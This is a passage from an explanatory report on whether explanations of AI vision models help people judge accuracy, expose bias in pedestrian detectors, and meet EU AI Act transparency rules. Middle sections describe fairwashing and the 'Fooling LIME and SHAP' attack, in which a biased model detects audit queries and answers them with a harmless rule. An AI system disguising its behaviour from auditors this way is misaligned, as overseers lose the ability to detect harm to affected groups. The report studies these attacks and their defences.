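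The effect on accuracy also depends on how often the AI is right. In this example, the reviewer accepts 90% of right outputs and catches 50% of wrong ones without explanations, but accepts 95% and catches 30% with them. If the AI were right 95% of the time, explanations would raise the reviewer's accuracy from 88% to about 92%. If it were right only half the time, they would lower accuracy from 70% to 62.5%. A study should therefore report both how often people accept right outputs and how often they catch wrong ones. The difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs is a useful summary, and here explanations reduce it from 40 points to 25.

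Similarly, people given the persuasive explanations relied more on the AI, but their reliance on its wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on its right ones.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of data. People did not become measurably worse at overriding wrong advice. But according to the paper, these results are not enough to conclude that people became better at telling right advice from wrong.

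### A trial with biased diagnostic models

In a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

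All the clinicians diagnosed two cases without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They also diagnosed six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. A randomly chosen group of 226 saw image-based explanations with the predictions, and the other 231 saw only the predictions. The table gives the change in accuracy from the baseline in percentage points.

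| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the explanations recovered about 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have made things slightly worse or undone more than half of the damage. The trial gives a hospital no good reason to rely on such explanations as protection against a biased model, though it doesn't prove they are useless. The harm from the biased predictions is much clearer, with an interval from 7.2 to 15.5 points.

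In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour attributes the result to clinicians having to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A doctor might notice that a map highlights an odd part of the X-ray without realising that this makes the prediction suspect. The trial had no group that was shown meaningless explanations, so the extra 1.5 points with the standard model could simply have come from clinicians looking at the X-rays more carefully.

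### HIVE: judging whether a prediction is right

Kim and colleagues ran 19 online studies with 950 participants in total. They tested Grad-CAM and three models with built-in explanations: BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches of the image, and ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which are prototype networks of the kind Rudin proposed. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird, one prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right. The researchers hid the species names so that participants could not use their own knowledge of birds.

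| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |

In the other main task, participants saw explanations for four possible answers and chose the species they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong. Guessing would give 25%, so the maps were almost no help when the model had made a mistake.

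Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to believe wrong predictions, which they call confirmation bias. Their results don't fully establish this, because no group worked without explanations. The names were hidden, so such a group would have had nothing to base its judgement on. The results do show that these explanations did little to help laypeople recognise errors.

### When attribution helps people predict a model

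Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people and analysed the results of about 720 who passed their checks. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without explanations. The first five images came with no explanation, a map from one of six attribution methods, or an uninformative map, depending on the participant's group. The uninformative map highlighted regions that stand out to the eye and did not depend on the model.

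Each of the three tasks represented a different use of explanations. In the first, the model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it distinguished two families of leaves that laypeople find hard to tell apart. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows the percentage of outputs people predicted correctly, averaged over the three rounds.

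| Group | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Uninformative map | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |

Grad-CAM helped most with the huskies and wolves. SmoothGrad was the only method with a statistically significant benefit in both of the first two tasks. None of the six methods helped with the foxes.

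Colin and colleagues think this is because attribution shows only where the evidence is, an objection Rudin also raised. Once people know that the background matters, they can predict many of the husky model's outputs. But knowing that a model uses a fox's ears doesn't tell them which ear shape it associates with which species. Colin and colleagues also found that methods helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, which supports their explanation. It is plausible, but they used only three tasks, and some other difference between the tasks could have produced the pattern.

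This suggests that maps are more likely to help a developer predict the pedestrian detector's behaviour if the detector relies on stripes, which are separate from the person, than if it confuses children with bollards. But a developer who can predict the behaviour won't necessarily recognise it as a fault. Adebayo and colleagues' participants overlooked shortcuts nobody had warned them about. They had to rate whether to deploy a model, which may give people less reason to look for a rule than having to predict the model's outputs.

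Colin and colleagues also say that a wrong explanation is worse than none, because the uninformative maps made people's predictions worse. The maps did so in only two of the three tasks, and the differences were small.

### What the pooled results add

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles. People given an AI's predictions and explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no support, and 0.09 standard deviations better than people who saw only the predictions (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation of participants' accuracy were 10 percentage points, adding explanations would improve accuracy by 0.9 points.

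Even this estimate may be too high, because the benefit over predictions alone was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but 0.05, and not statistically significant, in those with a low risk. Haag found no significant difference between attribution, counterfactuals and examples. But the analysis measured only the share of correct decisions, so an average close to zero could hide the kind of trade-off in the worked example.

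The results in Müller's review are more varied. Of the 47 studies that compared saliency maps with no explanation, 55% found a benefit on at least one measure or in at least one condition, 30% found harm and 70% found no effect, counted the same way. The benefits were usually limited to wrong predictions when the task was to understand the AI, and to correct predictions when the task was to classify the image. The second pattern is worrying for safety because people classifying images with an AI need the most help when it is wrong.

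Medical reviews from 2026 report similarly mixed findings. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counts 13 studies of explanations and performance, of which five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the saliency map was not statistically significant.

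Some of the most impressive results come from weak study designs. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM heatmaps and read about 25% faster. But they had always read the same scans without the heatmaps beforehand, so both gains might come from seeing the scans a second time.

### Drivers have only seconds

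There is much less evidence about driving. Müller excluded studies of video, and participants in the CW-Net studies were asked to predict a car's behaviour, not to take over in an emergency.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of how drivers take over from automated cars, gives an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. The averages of the individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 38 metres in 2.72 seconds.

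Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, argue that explanations, including real-time ones, can make driving safer, but note that a takeover usually lasts only a few seconds. An explanation may be more useful before an emergency, for example if it warns the driver that the car has been ignoring cyclists. A simulator study should therefore test explanations given during a drive separately from those that appear in an emergency. In both cases, it should compare the explanation with a plain display of the detector's boxes, count late and needless takeovers, and measure time spent looking away from the road. Takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators, so a good result would still need confirmation on a test track.

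### Is the explanation, the interface or the task to blame?

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when an explanation doesn't help. Colin and colleagues blame a limit of attribution itself. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE's interface, which hid some of the values that prototype models use and sorted the prototypes by class, though many of the models don't. This criticism has some merit, but Kim and colleagues simplified HIVE's explanations because ProtoTree's full tree, with 511 decision nodes, overwhelmed people in pilot studies. If people can use a method only in a simplified form, it has a practical problem whichever version researchers test.

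The task may also be unsuitable, as Müller's results suggest, or the study may be too small. With 50 people in each of two groups, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations. Detecting Haag's average of 0.09 would take about 1,900 people per group. A small study that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that the explanation doesn't help, although an effect as small as Haag's average may not matter in practice.

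*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) distinguishes the value an explanation could have if people used it as well as possible from the value they actually get. For two earlier studies of text classification, it estimates that ideal use of the explanations could have raised accuracy by roughly 10% and 15% over the AI's prediction alone. Where the potential value is high and the actual value is close to zero, the explanation contains useful information that people aren't using.

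For the pedestrian detector, a team could investigate this with planted shortcuts. It would randomly assign developers to groups and ask them to predict which pedestrians a detector will miss in new frames. Three groups are essential:

1. The model alone, with its boxes and scores.
2. The model with a saliency map.
3. The model with a deliberately uninformative map in the same colours.

The third group matters because people respond to simply being given an explanation, whatever it contains. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey, cites a finding that even a meaningless number presented as an explanation led both experts and laypeople to trust an AI too much. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), in which people guessed ages from photographs, included groups shown random maps or maps from a model that relied on spurious features.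 For the detector, a blob at the centre of each box might serve as the uninformative explanation. A map that points to the wrong place would mislead people instead, which would make the real map look better than it is.

Comparing these three groups can separate the effect of the map's content from the effect of having any map. But if all three do equally well, the team still won't know why the map failed. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing explanations with ones written by people, so a fourth group could get a correct sentence such as "This detector often misses pedestrians away from zebra crossings."

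| Result | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| The real map helps more than the uninformative one | The map's content is useful |
| Both maps help equally | People benefit from looking more carefully, not from the content |
| Neither map helps, but the sentence does | The task is suitable, so the fault lies in the map or its display |
| Nothing helps | The task is unsuitable or the study is too small |

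If only the sentence helps, the team can give the same maps to specialists with unlimited time. If the specialists can identify the shortcut, the maps contain the information and the developers need a better display or more training. If they can't, the problem is probably the explanation method.

Each developer should be in only one group, to avoid the problem with the radiologists' second reading. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) instead reveals the prediction and the explanation in stages within the same decision. This design needs fewer people, but some of them should get a second look without an explanation, so that researchers don't mistake the benefit of extra time for a benefit of the explanation. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, also advises researchers to run a pilot and register their plans in advance.

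The number of wrong outputs in the study matters as much as the number of people. To detect a fall in caught errors from 50% to 30%, as in the worked example, a team needs about 90 independent judgements of wrong outputs per group. If each developer judges 20 outputs and four are wrong, each group needs at least 23 developers, and more in practice because one person's judgements tend to be similar. Showing each developer more wrong outputs would reduce the number of developers needed, but developers who see a mistake in every second frame may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

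## Whether explanations can establish fairness

A developer who can predict a detector's misses from its saliency maps still doesn't know whether it misses some groups of people more often than others. A workable definition of fairness for a pedestrian detector is that its error rates are comparable across groups in comparable conditions. The most dangerous error is a miss, so the basic measure for age is the difference between two miss rates:

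$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{children missed}}{\text{all children}} - \frac{\text{adults missed}}{\text{all adults}}$$

The result of a fairness test can depend on which conditions are treated as comparable. A car has to stop for a child 20 metres away just as it does for an adult at that distance, so the test should compare people at the same distance, in the same light and equally visible. It shouldn't compare only people who are equally tall in the image, because that would match nearby children with distant adults. A detector could pass such a test and still miss children far more often than adults on the same street. Matching by height in the image is useful later, when the team looks for the cause of a gap in detection rates.

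### Miss rates by age and skin tone

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) reported clearly worse performance on children. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues ran eight detectors on four sets of street images in which two annotators had labelled the pedestrians as children or adults. Only one set had labels for skin tone. The table gives the percentage of people missed by four of the detectors and the average for all eight.

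| Detector | Adults | Children | Light-skinned | Dark-skinned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 14.36 | 44.33 | 8.33 | 4.44 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.24 | 26.06 | 5.91 | 3.30 |
| CSP | 37.74 | 50.42 | 61.38 | 64.77 |
| PRNet | 44.69 | 61.25 | 59.65 | 59.44 |
| **Average of all eight** | **23.75** | **43.89** | **30.15** | **29.71** |

On average, the detectors missed children almost twice as often as adults, a gap of 20.14 percentage points. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

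The evidence on skin tone is much less clear. The average difference was 0.44 points, but it combines differences in opposite directions. Three general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often, by 2.17 to 3.90 points. Three of the four pedestrian-specific detectors missed dark-skinned people more often, though not significantly. For CSP, the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 points in favour of dark-skinned people to 7.2 points against them, so a sizeable gap remains possible. Still, Kuznietsov and colleagues cite the paper for a skin-tone finding that its current version doesn't support.

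The overall age gap of 20.14 points may understate the problem, because the gap was larger both by day (22.45 points) and at night (25.48 points). All groups are harder to detect at night, and the reported rates imply that about 26% of the adults but only 12% of the children appeared in night images. The children's images were therefore easier overall, which narrowed the combined gap.

The study also left out people less than 50 pixels tall or more than slightly hidden. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.7-metre adult is 50 pixels tall at 34 metres, and a 1.1-metre child at 22 metres. Between these distances, the cutoff excludes only the child, so the gap at equal distances could be even larger.

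Small samples can also make a detector look fair. Li and colleagues report that three of the four pedestrian-specific detectors no longer had a significant age gap in rain. But the average gap was about the same in rain (21.57 points) as in dry weather (21.28 points). The miss rates are consistent with a sample of only 20 children in rain, which was too small to confirm the gap for each detector.

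All eight detectors are research models, so these figures don't describe any particular car. They are still a strong reason to count misses by age before claiming that a detector is fair.

### A gap that the maps do not show

Suppose a team tests its own detector on 1,000 children and 1,000 adults at matched distances. The detector misses 200 children and 100 adults, a gap of 10 points. The 95% interval is about 7 to 13 points:

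$$0.10 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{1{,}000} + \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.10 \pm 0.03$$

The team also computes D-RISE maps for the 800 children and 900 adults that the detector found. In both groups, 90% of the maps peak on the person, and the head and upper body matter most. The maps do not show the gap because they cover only people the detector found.

The team could compute maps for hand-drawn boxes around the missed people, but counting those people would already reveal the gap in miss rates. Maps can also differ between groups that the detector misses equally often. For example, a detector might recognise children mainly by their heads and adults mainly by their legs, yet miss 10% of each.

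### The argument from explanation to fairness

Many researchers nevertheless expect explanations to make AI fairer. *Beyond XAI* (2023) reports that, in one survey, 26 of the 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability also discuss fairness. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) states that it is clear from the literature that XAI "strongly supports" fairness. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) argues that explanations can help uncover bias and thus ensure fair decisions.

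*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) examines claims about these benefits in 175 articles and sorts them into seven types. Some claims are about measuring unfairness, finding its sources or reducing it, and others are about how people judge or perceive fairness. Deck and colleagues conclude that many claims are vague, lack a moral argument for the idea of fairness they rely on, or overstate what the methods can do.

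To get from an explanation to the conclusion that a system is fair, the argument needs roughly three premises:

1. The explanation shows what the model used.
2. A model that doesn't use a protected trait, such as age or skin tone, is fair.
3. If the model does use one unfairly, people will notice and correct it.

The tests of faithfulness already cast doubt on the first premise, which is even weaker when a company has a reason to hide something. The second premise does not hold for pedestrian detectors, even if the explanation is perfect.

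### Unequal results without a protected trait

Leaving protected traits out of a detector's input is not enough to make it fair. Camera-based detectors receive pixels, with no entry for age or skin tone, and this was true of the eight that missed so many children.

Detectors can still rely on proxies, which are features that correlate with a protected trait. Imagine that the detector relies on the stripes of zebra crossings. It misses 5% of pedestrians on crossings and 30% of those elsewhere, whatever their age. In the test frames, 60% of the children but only 20% of the adults are away from crossings. The miss rates are then

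$$\text{children: } 0.4 \times 5\% + 0.6 \times 30\% = 20\%$$

$$\text{adults: } 0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 10\%$$

This produces the same 10-point gap, although age itself does not affect detection. A faithful map would highlight the stripes, but a developer would see this as unfair to children only if she also knew where the children in the frames were walking.

Deck and colleagues point out that popular methods such as LIME and SHAP don't account for such correlations. Even when a model receives the protected trait as an input, a low importance score for that trait doesn't guarantee equal results.

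Using a protected trait can also make a system fairer. A detector that recognised children could accept their boxes at a confidence of 0.3 instead of 0.5, which would miss fewer children but raise more false alarms. Deck and colleagues give the example of college admissions, where some applicants can afford training and repeat attempts at a standardised test. The same score may therefore predict success differently for different groups, and a model that includes group membership as an input can adjust for this. Both systems would score worse in an audit that penalised any use of a protected trait.

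### Explanations that hide bias

A company that fears an audit may prefer an explanation that makes its model look fair. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, wrote a program that produces such explanations automatically. It searches for short lists of if-then rules that imitate an unfair model, and tries to minimise

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

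Disagreement is the share of cases in which the rules and the model give different answers. Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, and $K$ is the number of rules. The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly the search favours lists that look fair, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly it favours short ones. The program produces many lists, from which the company can show the auditor the most convenient. In tests on census income data and on criminal records from Florida, some lists imitated the models closely but were considerably less unfair.

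A surrogate model can closely match a detector overall and still hide a disparity that affects a small group. Only 591 of the 20,115 pedestrians whom Li and colleagues labelled by age were children. A surrogate that wrongly classified 119 missed children as detected would understate the miss rate for children by 20 percentage points, yet it would agree with the detector on 99.4% of all pedestrians.

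Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that such explanations also work for new cases and can carry over to other models. They expect auditors to have difficulty detecting these explanations in practice.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a biased model can be disguised from these two explanation methods. Both methods query a model with artificially altered inputs, which often look different from real ones. The disguised model can check for this difference, making biased decisions on real inputs and following a harmless rule on the altered ones. The explanation then mostly describes the harmless rule. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence.

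D-RISE also relies on artificial images, so a dishonest supplier could in principle disguise a pedestrian detector in a similar way. Counting missed pedestrians in ordinary camera frames would still expose the bias, because the disguise doesn't change the detector's output on those frames.

Companies can also hide bias just by choosing which explanation to give. In an example from *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023), a bank that favours one demographic group tells a rejected applicant that they would have received the loan with twice the income. The bank doesn't mention that they would also have received it if they belonged to the favoured group, though both explanations could be true.

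In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) go further and claim that post hoc methods can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair. Their proof relies on a disguised model like the one in the LIME and SHAP attack. It covers methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, so it doesn't apply to Grad-CAM. It also assumes that the disguise works on every input the auditor tries. Even where the proof holds, an auditor can measure miss rates from inputs and outputs alone.

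### Whether people notice and correct unfairness

The wording of an explanation affects whether people see a problem. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 online participants to judge a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The model used race as an input. Some participants judged a version trained on the original data, and others judged one trained on data altered to reduce racial bias. Each participant saw one of four styles of explanation and rated the fairness of six predictions from 1 to 7.

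| Style | What the participant learned |
|---|---|
| Influence | How strongly each feature counts in the model |
| Demographic | How often people in each category had the predicted outcome |
| Sensitivity | Which change, such as a different race, would have altered this prediction |
| Case | How often similar people in the training data had the predicted outcome |

The sensitivity and case explanations, which concern a single prediction, were better at exposing cases in which changing only the defendant's race would have changed the result. But sensitivity explanations significantly lowered fairness ratings only among participants who already thought using race was unfair. About a third of participants thought using race was fair or were neutral, and they did not rate the original model as less fair than the altered one. This pattern was statistically significant only when the researchers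 included participants' prior views in the analysis, so it needs replication.

Reviewers also have to see the cases that reveal unfairness. Dodge and colleagues found 23 cases in which race alone decided the prediction and 992 in which it didn't. They showed each participant six cases, two of them from the 23. If they had drawn the six at random, only about 13% of participants would have seen any of the 23.

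Noticing unfairness doesn't correct it, either. Deck and colleagues conclude that existing methods give people limited practical help in making decisions fairer. In the Michigan trial with doctors, image explanations did little to offset a biased model. In a car, nobody reviews each detection before the planner uses it, so the developers have to make the correction, and they need to know that there is a gap.

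### Explanations that are worse for some groups

An explanation method may work well for most people but badly for a minority. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested how closely simple models imitated black-box models for groups defined by sex or race. The black-box models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, passed the bar exam, died in intensive care or reoffended. One of their measures compares the overall fidelity with that of the worst-off group:

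$$\Delta = \max_j\,(\text{overall fidelity} - \text{fidelity for group } j)$$

One measure of fidelity is the share of cases in which the simple model used as an explanation gives the same answer as the original model. For disadvantaged groups, this share was up to 21% lower than the average. Giving the groups more balanced weight when training the simple models reduced the differences in some settings but didn't eliminate them.

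A surrogate's overall agreement with a detector can hide lower agreement on a small group. If a surrogate agreed with the pedestrian detector on 95% of adults and 75% of children, and children made up 3% of pedestrians, its overall agreement would still be 94.4%.

Balagopalan and colleagues also prove that an explanation misstates the gap between two groups by exactly the difference between its average errors for them. In the example with 1,000 children and 1,000 adults, the detector finds 80% of the children and 90% of the adults. If the surrogate overstates these rates by 12 points for children and 2 points for adults, its rate is 92% for both groups, which hides the 10-point gap.

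These results come from tabular data, not images. For saliency maps, a team could run the deletion test separately for children and adults, using a random ranking as a baseline for each group and removing a fixed share of the person's bounding box at each step.

Popoola and Sheppard propose a general definition of fair explanations, which they call conditional invariance:

$$P(E(X) \in \cdot \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x,\ A = a) = P(E(X) \in \cdot \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x,\ A = b)$$

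$E(X)$ is the explanation for an input $X$, $A$ is the protected trait with values $a$ and $b$, and $X_{\text{rel}}$ contains the features relevant to the task. Among people with the same task-relevant features, every kind of explanation should be equally common in both groups.

A detector can meet this condition and still miss a larger share of children than adults. Suppose that, at any distance and in any light, 80% of the maps highlight the head and the other 20% highlight the upper body, for both children and adults. This includes the maps for missed people whose boxes the team drew by hand. But the detector gives children lower scores, so more of them fall below its threshold, and it misses 20% of children and 10% of adults. The maps don't show the difference in scores because they have been rescaled.

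Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that a model can produce fair results without fair explanations. In their example, two loan applicants differ only in their group and both get the loan, but the model penalises one of them more heavily for debt. Their definition also requires a judgement about which features are relevant, because it excludes proxies for the protected trait. For a pedestrian detector, someone has to decide whether a person's height in the image is a relevant feature or a proxy for age.

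### Finding the cause of a measured gap

Explanations are more useful once a team has measured a gap and wants to know its cause. Li and colleagues suggest that the detectors miss children because children are small in the image. They show that both children and missed pedestrians tend to have small bounding boxes, but didn't compare children and adults of the same height in pixels, so other causes remain possible. A team can use explanations to list possible causes and then test each one by changing only that factor.

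| Suspected cause | What might suggest it | Controlled test |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A surrogate model ranks height in pixels as the best predictor of misses | Shrink images of adults until they are as tall as children at the same distance |
| Occlusion | Maps for missed children show support only from the head, above a parked car | Cover the same share of children and adults with the same object |
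| Lighting | A surrogate ranks darkness highly for missed children | Darken daytime frames equally and compare the rise in each group's miss rate |
| Crossings | Maps highlight the stripes | Paint out the stripes, with a patch of plain road as a control |

In the first test, the team could shrink the frames with adults, fill the edges with a plain border, and run the detector again. As a control, it would add a similar border to the original frames without shrinking the people. If the adults' miss rate rises from 10% to 19% in the shrunken frames and stays at 10% in the control, size can account for about 9 points of the 10-point gap. If the miss rate rises only to 11%, size explains little of the gap, and the team should test the stripes next.

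The likely fix depends on the cause of the gap. If the cause is size, a sharper camera or more small pedestrians in the training data might help. If the detector relies on the stripes of crossings, training it on more pedestrians away from crossings would help. Knowing the cause doesn't excuse the gap, because a child the detector misses for being small is in just as much danger as one it misses for another reason.

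After the repair, the team has to count misses again on new frames, which requires a lot of data. Suppose the detector now misses 10% of children and 10% of adults. The team would need about 3,500 children and as many adults to have an 80% chance of ruling out, with a 95% confidence interval, a miss rate 2 percentage points higher for children. The four datasets that Li and colleagues used contain only 591 labelled children in total.

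## Whether explanations make a system transparent, and what they reveal about private data

People use "transparency" for several different kinds of information, including a notice that AI is in use, a detector's miss rates, a saliency map and a recording of a crash. An explanation method supplies only one of these, the saliency map. A parent who wants to know how often a car's detector misses children needs its miss rates, not a saliency map.

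### Four kinds of transparency

Recital 27 of the EU AI Act, which *Transparency Obligations* quotes, includes under transparency traceability and explainability, making people aware that they are dealing with an AI system, and telling deployers (the organisations that use the system, such as hospitals) what it can and cannot do.

| Kind | Example for the pedestrian detector | Who needs it most | What an explanation method adds |
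|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that AI is used | A notice that software can brake the car | Passengers and pedestrians | Nothing |
| Documentation of data and limits | Miss rates for children and adults by distance and light | Buyers and regulators | At most a lead, such as a suspected reliance on stripes |
| Records of what happened | Frames, boxes, scores and software version before a crash | Investigators and courts | Nothing, though it needs these records as input |
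| Reasons for one output | Why the detector drew no box around someone | Developers and investigators | A hypothesis to test |

Guidelines from PANELFIT, a European project on the ethics and law of information technology, call for timely explanations that suit the recipient, as EASA's do. Under the PANELFIT guidelines, organisations should also explain how much a system influences their decisions and why they use it, which no method can compute from the model.

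### What EU law requires

Most of the AI Act's transparency duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that needs an outside assessment under one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, such as remote biometric identification. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The European Commission publishes the amended provisions online, including *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 86*.

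Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must give the system's tested accuracy, the circumstances that may reduce it and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". The article doesn't mention saliency maps or any other technique. A guide by the appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* project links explainability techniques to several of the article's paragraphs. These techniques may well help a provider comply, but they aren't compulsory. The instructions must be correct, so a provider that tells doctors a map shows why the model flagged a lesion needs evidence that the map is faithful.

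**Article 14**, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". Such tools are only an example, so the article doesn't require them. The same paragraph requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too readily. Since explanations sometimes lead people to accept more wrong outputs, a provider who adds explanation maps to help overseers interpret a system should check that the maps don't increase this bias.

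Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer, not the company that built the model. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If a stadium turned a man away because a face-recognition system matched him to a banned visitor, he would need to know that there was a match, how strong it was and whether an employee checked it. A map of the facial features the system relied on would help him much less. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organisation, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. AlgoSoc expects the right to have limited practical impact, partly because the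 EU's data-protection regulation, the GDPR, already contains an equivalent one.

The rules for a perception model therefore depend on the product it goes into:

| System | Category | Articles 13 and 14 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian detector in a car | Annex I, Section B | Not directly | No |
| Obstacle detector in an aircraft | Annex I, Section B | Not directly | No |
| Lesion detector in a high-risk medical device | Annex I, Section A | From 2 August 2028 | Only if Annex III also lists its use |
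| Pedestrian detector as a safety component of traffic control | Annex III, point 2 | From 2 December 2027 | No, point 2 is excluded |
| Remote face recognition | Annex III, point 1 | From 2 December 2027 | Yes, with exceptions |

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guidance confirms that point 2 of Annex III of the EU AI Act covers safety components used in managing road traffic. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* series confirms that the right to an explanation in Article 86 doesn't apply to them.

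Separate laws, listed in Section B, govern cars and aircraft. Only a few provisions of the AI Act apply directly to high-risk systems in these products, and Articles 13, 14 and 86 are not among them. Neither is Article 50, which, according to European Commission guidance, requires from 2 August 2026 that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system. The AI Act therefore doesn't directly require any of the four kinds of transparency for the detector in a car. Under the Omnibus, the sectoral laws are expected to incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 in due course. For aviation, the Omnibus obliges the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adopts further rules on AI safety components.

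The Omnibus moved only machinery to Section B, so medical devices stay in Section A and the Act applies directly to high-risk ones. The Omnibus also instructs the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where it may limit particular duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, because product law already gives equal or better protection. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026), published before the Omnibus became law. A maker of lesion detectors should check the status of the Commission's limits and of this proposal before planning its documentation around Article 13.

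A system already on the market when its rules start to apply must follow them only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Omnibus also postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but it doesn't postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86, which depends on that classification. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can use this right before December 2027.

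### When the provider and the recipient disagree

Suppose a car hits the man who stepped out between parked cars, and he sues its maker. The maker would prefer an explanation that blames the parked cars for hiding his legs over one that blames the detector's reliance on stripes. Bordt and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that post hoc explanations are unsuitable for such disputes. Their argument has roughly four steps:

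1. An algorithm has a coarse and incomplete view of the world, which limits what its explanations can mention. The detector has no concept of a man hurrying to catch a bus.
2. Even within that limited view, there is no single correct explanation, so whoever produces one has choices to make.
3. A provider whose interests conflict with the recipient's wants an accurate model and explanations that nobody can contest.
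4. The available choices are enough to produce such explanations, even if the provider doesn't tune them against a particular method.

The last step is what separates this from disguising a biased model, because the maker doesn't have to tamper with anything. With two masking methods, four replacement values and three possible target boxes, it can compute 24 maps of the same miss. If each had an independent 10% chance of pointing to the parked cars, the chance that at least one did would be

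$$1 - 0.9^{24} \approx 92\%$$

In reality the maps would be similar to one another, so the chance would be lower, but the man would see only the map the maker chose.

The argument is convincing for saliency maps but, like Rudin's, weaker for experiments. If the maker reports that painting stripes under the man makes the detector draw a box, anyone with the same detector can check it, although the maker can still choose which experiments to report. The argument is also weaker when a developer is debugging her own detector, since she gains nothing by deceiving herself, though a team that is late for a launch might still be tempted to accept a reassuring map.

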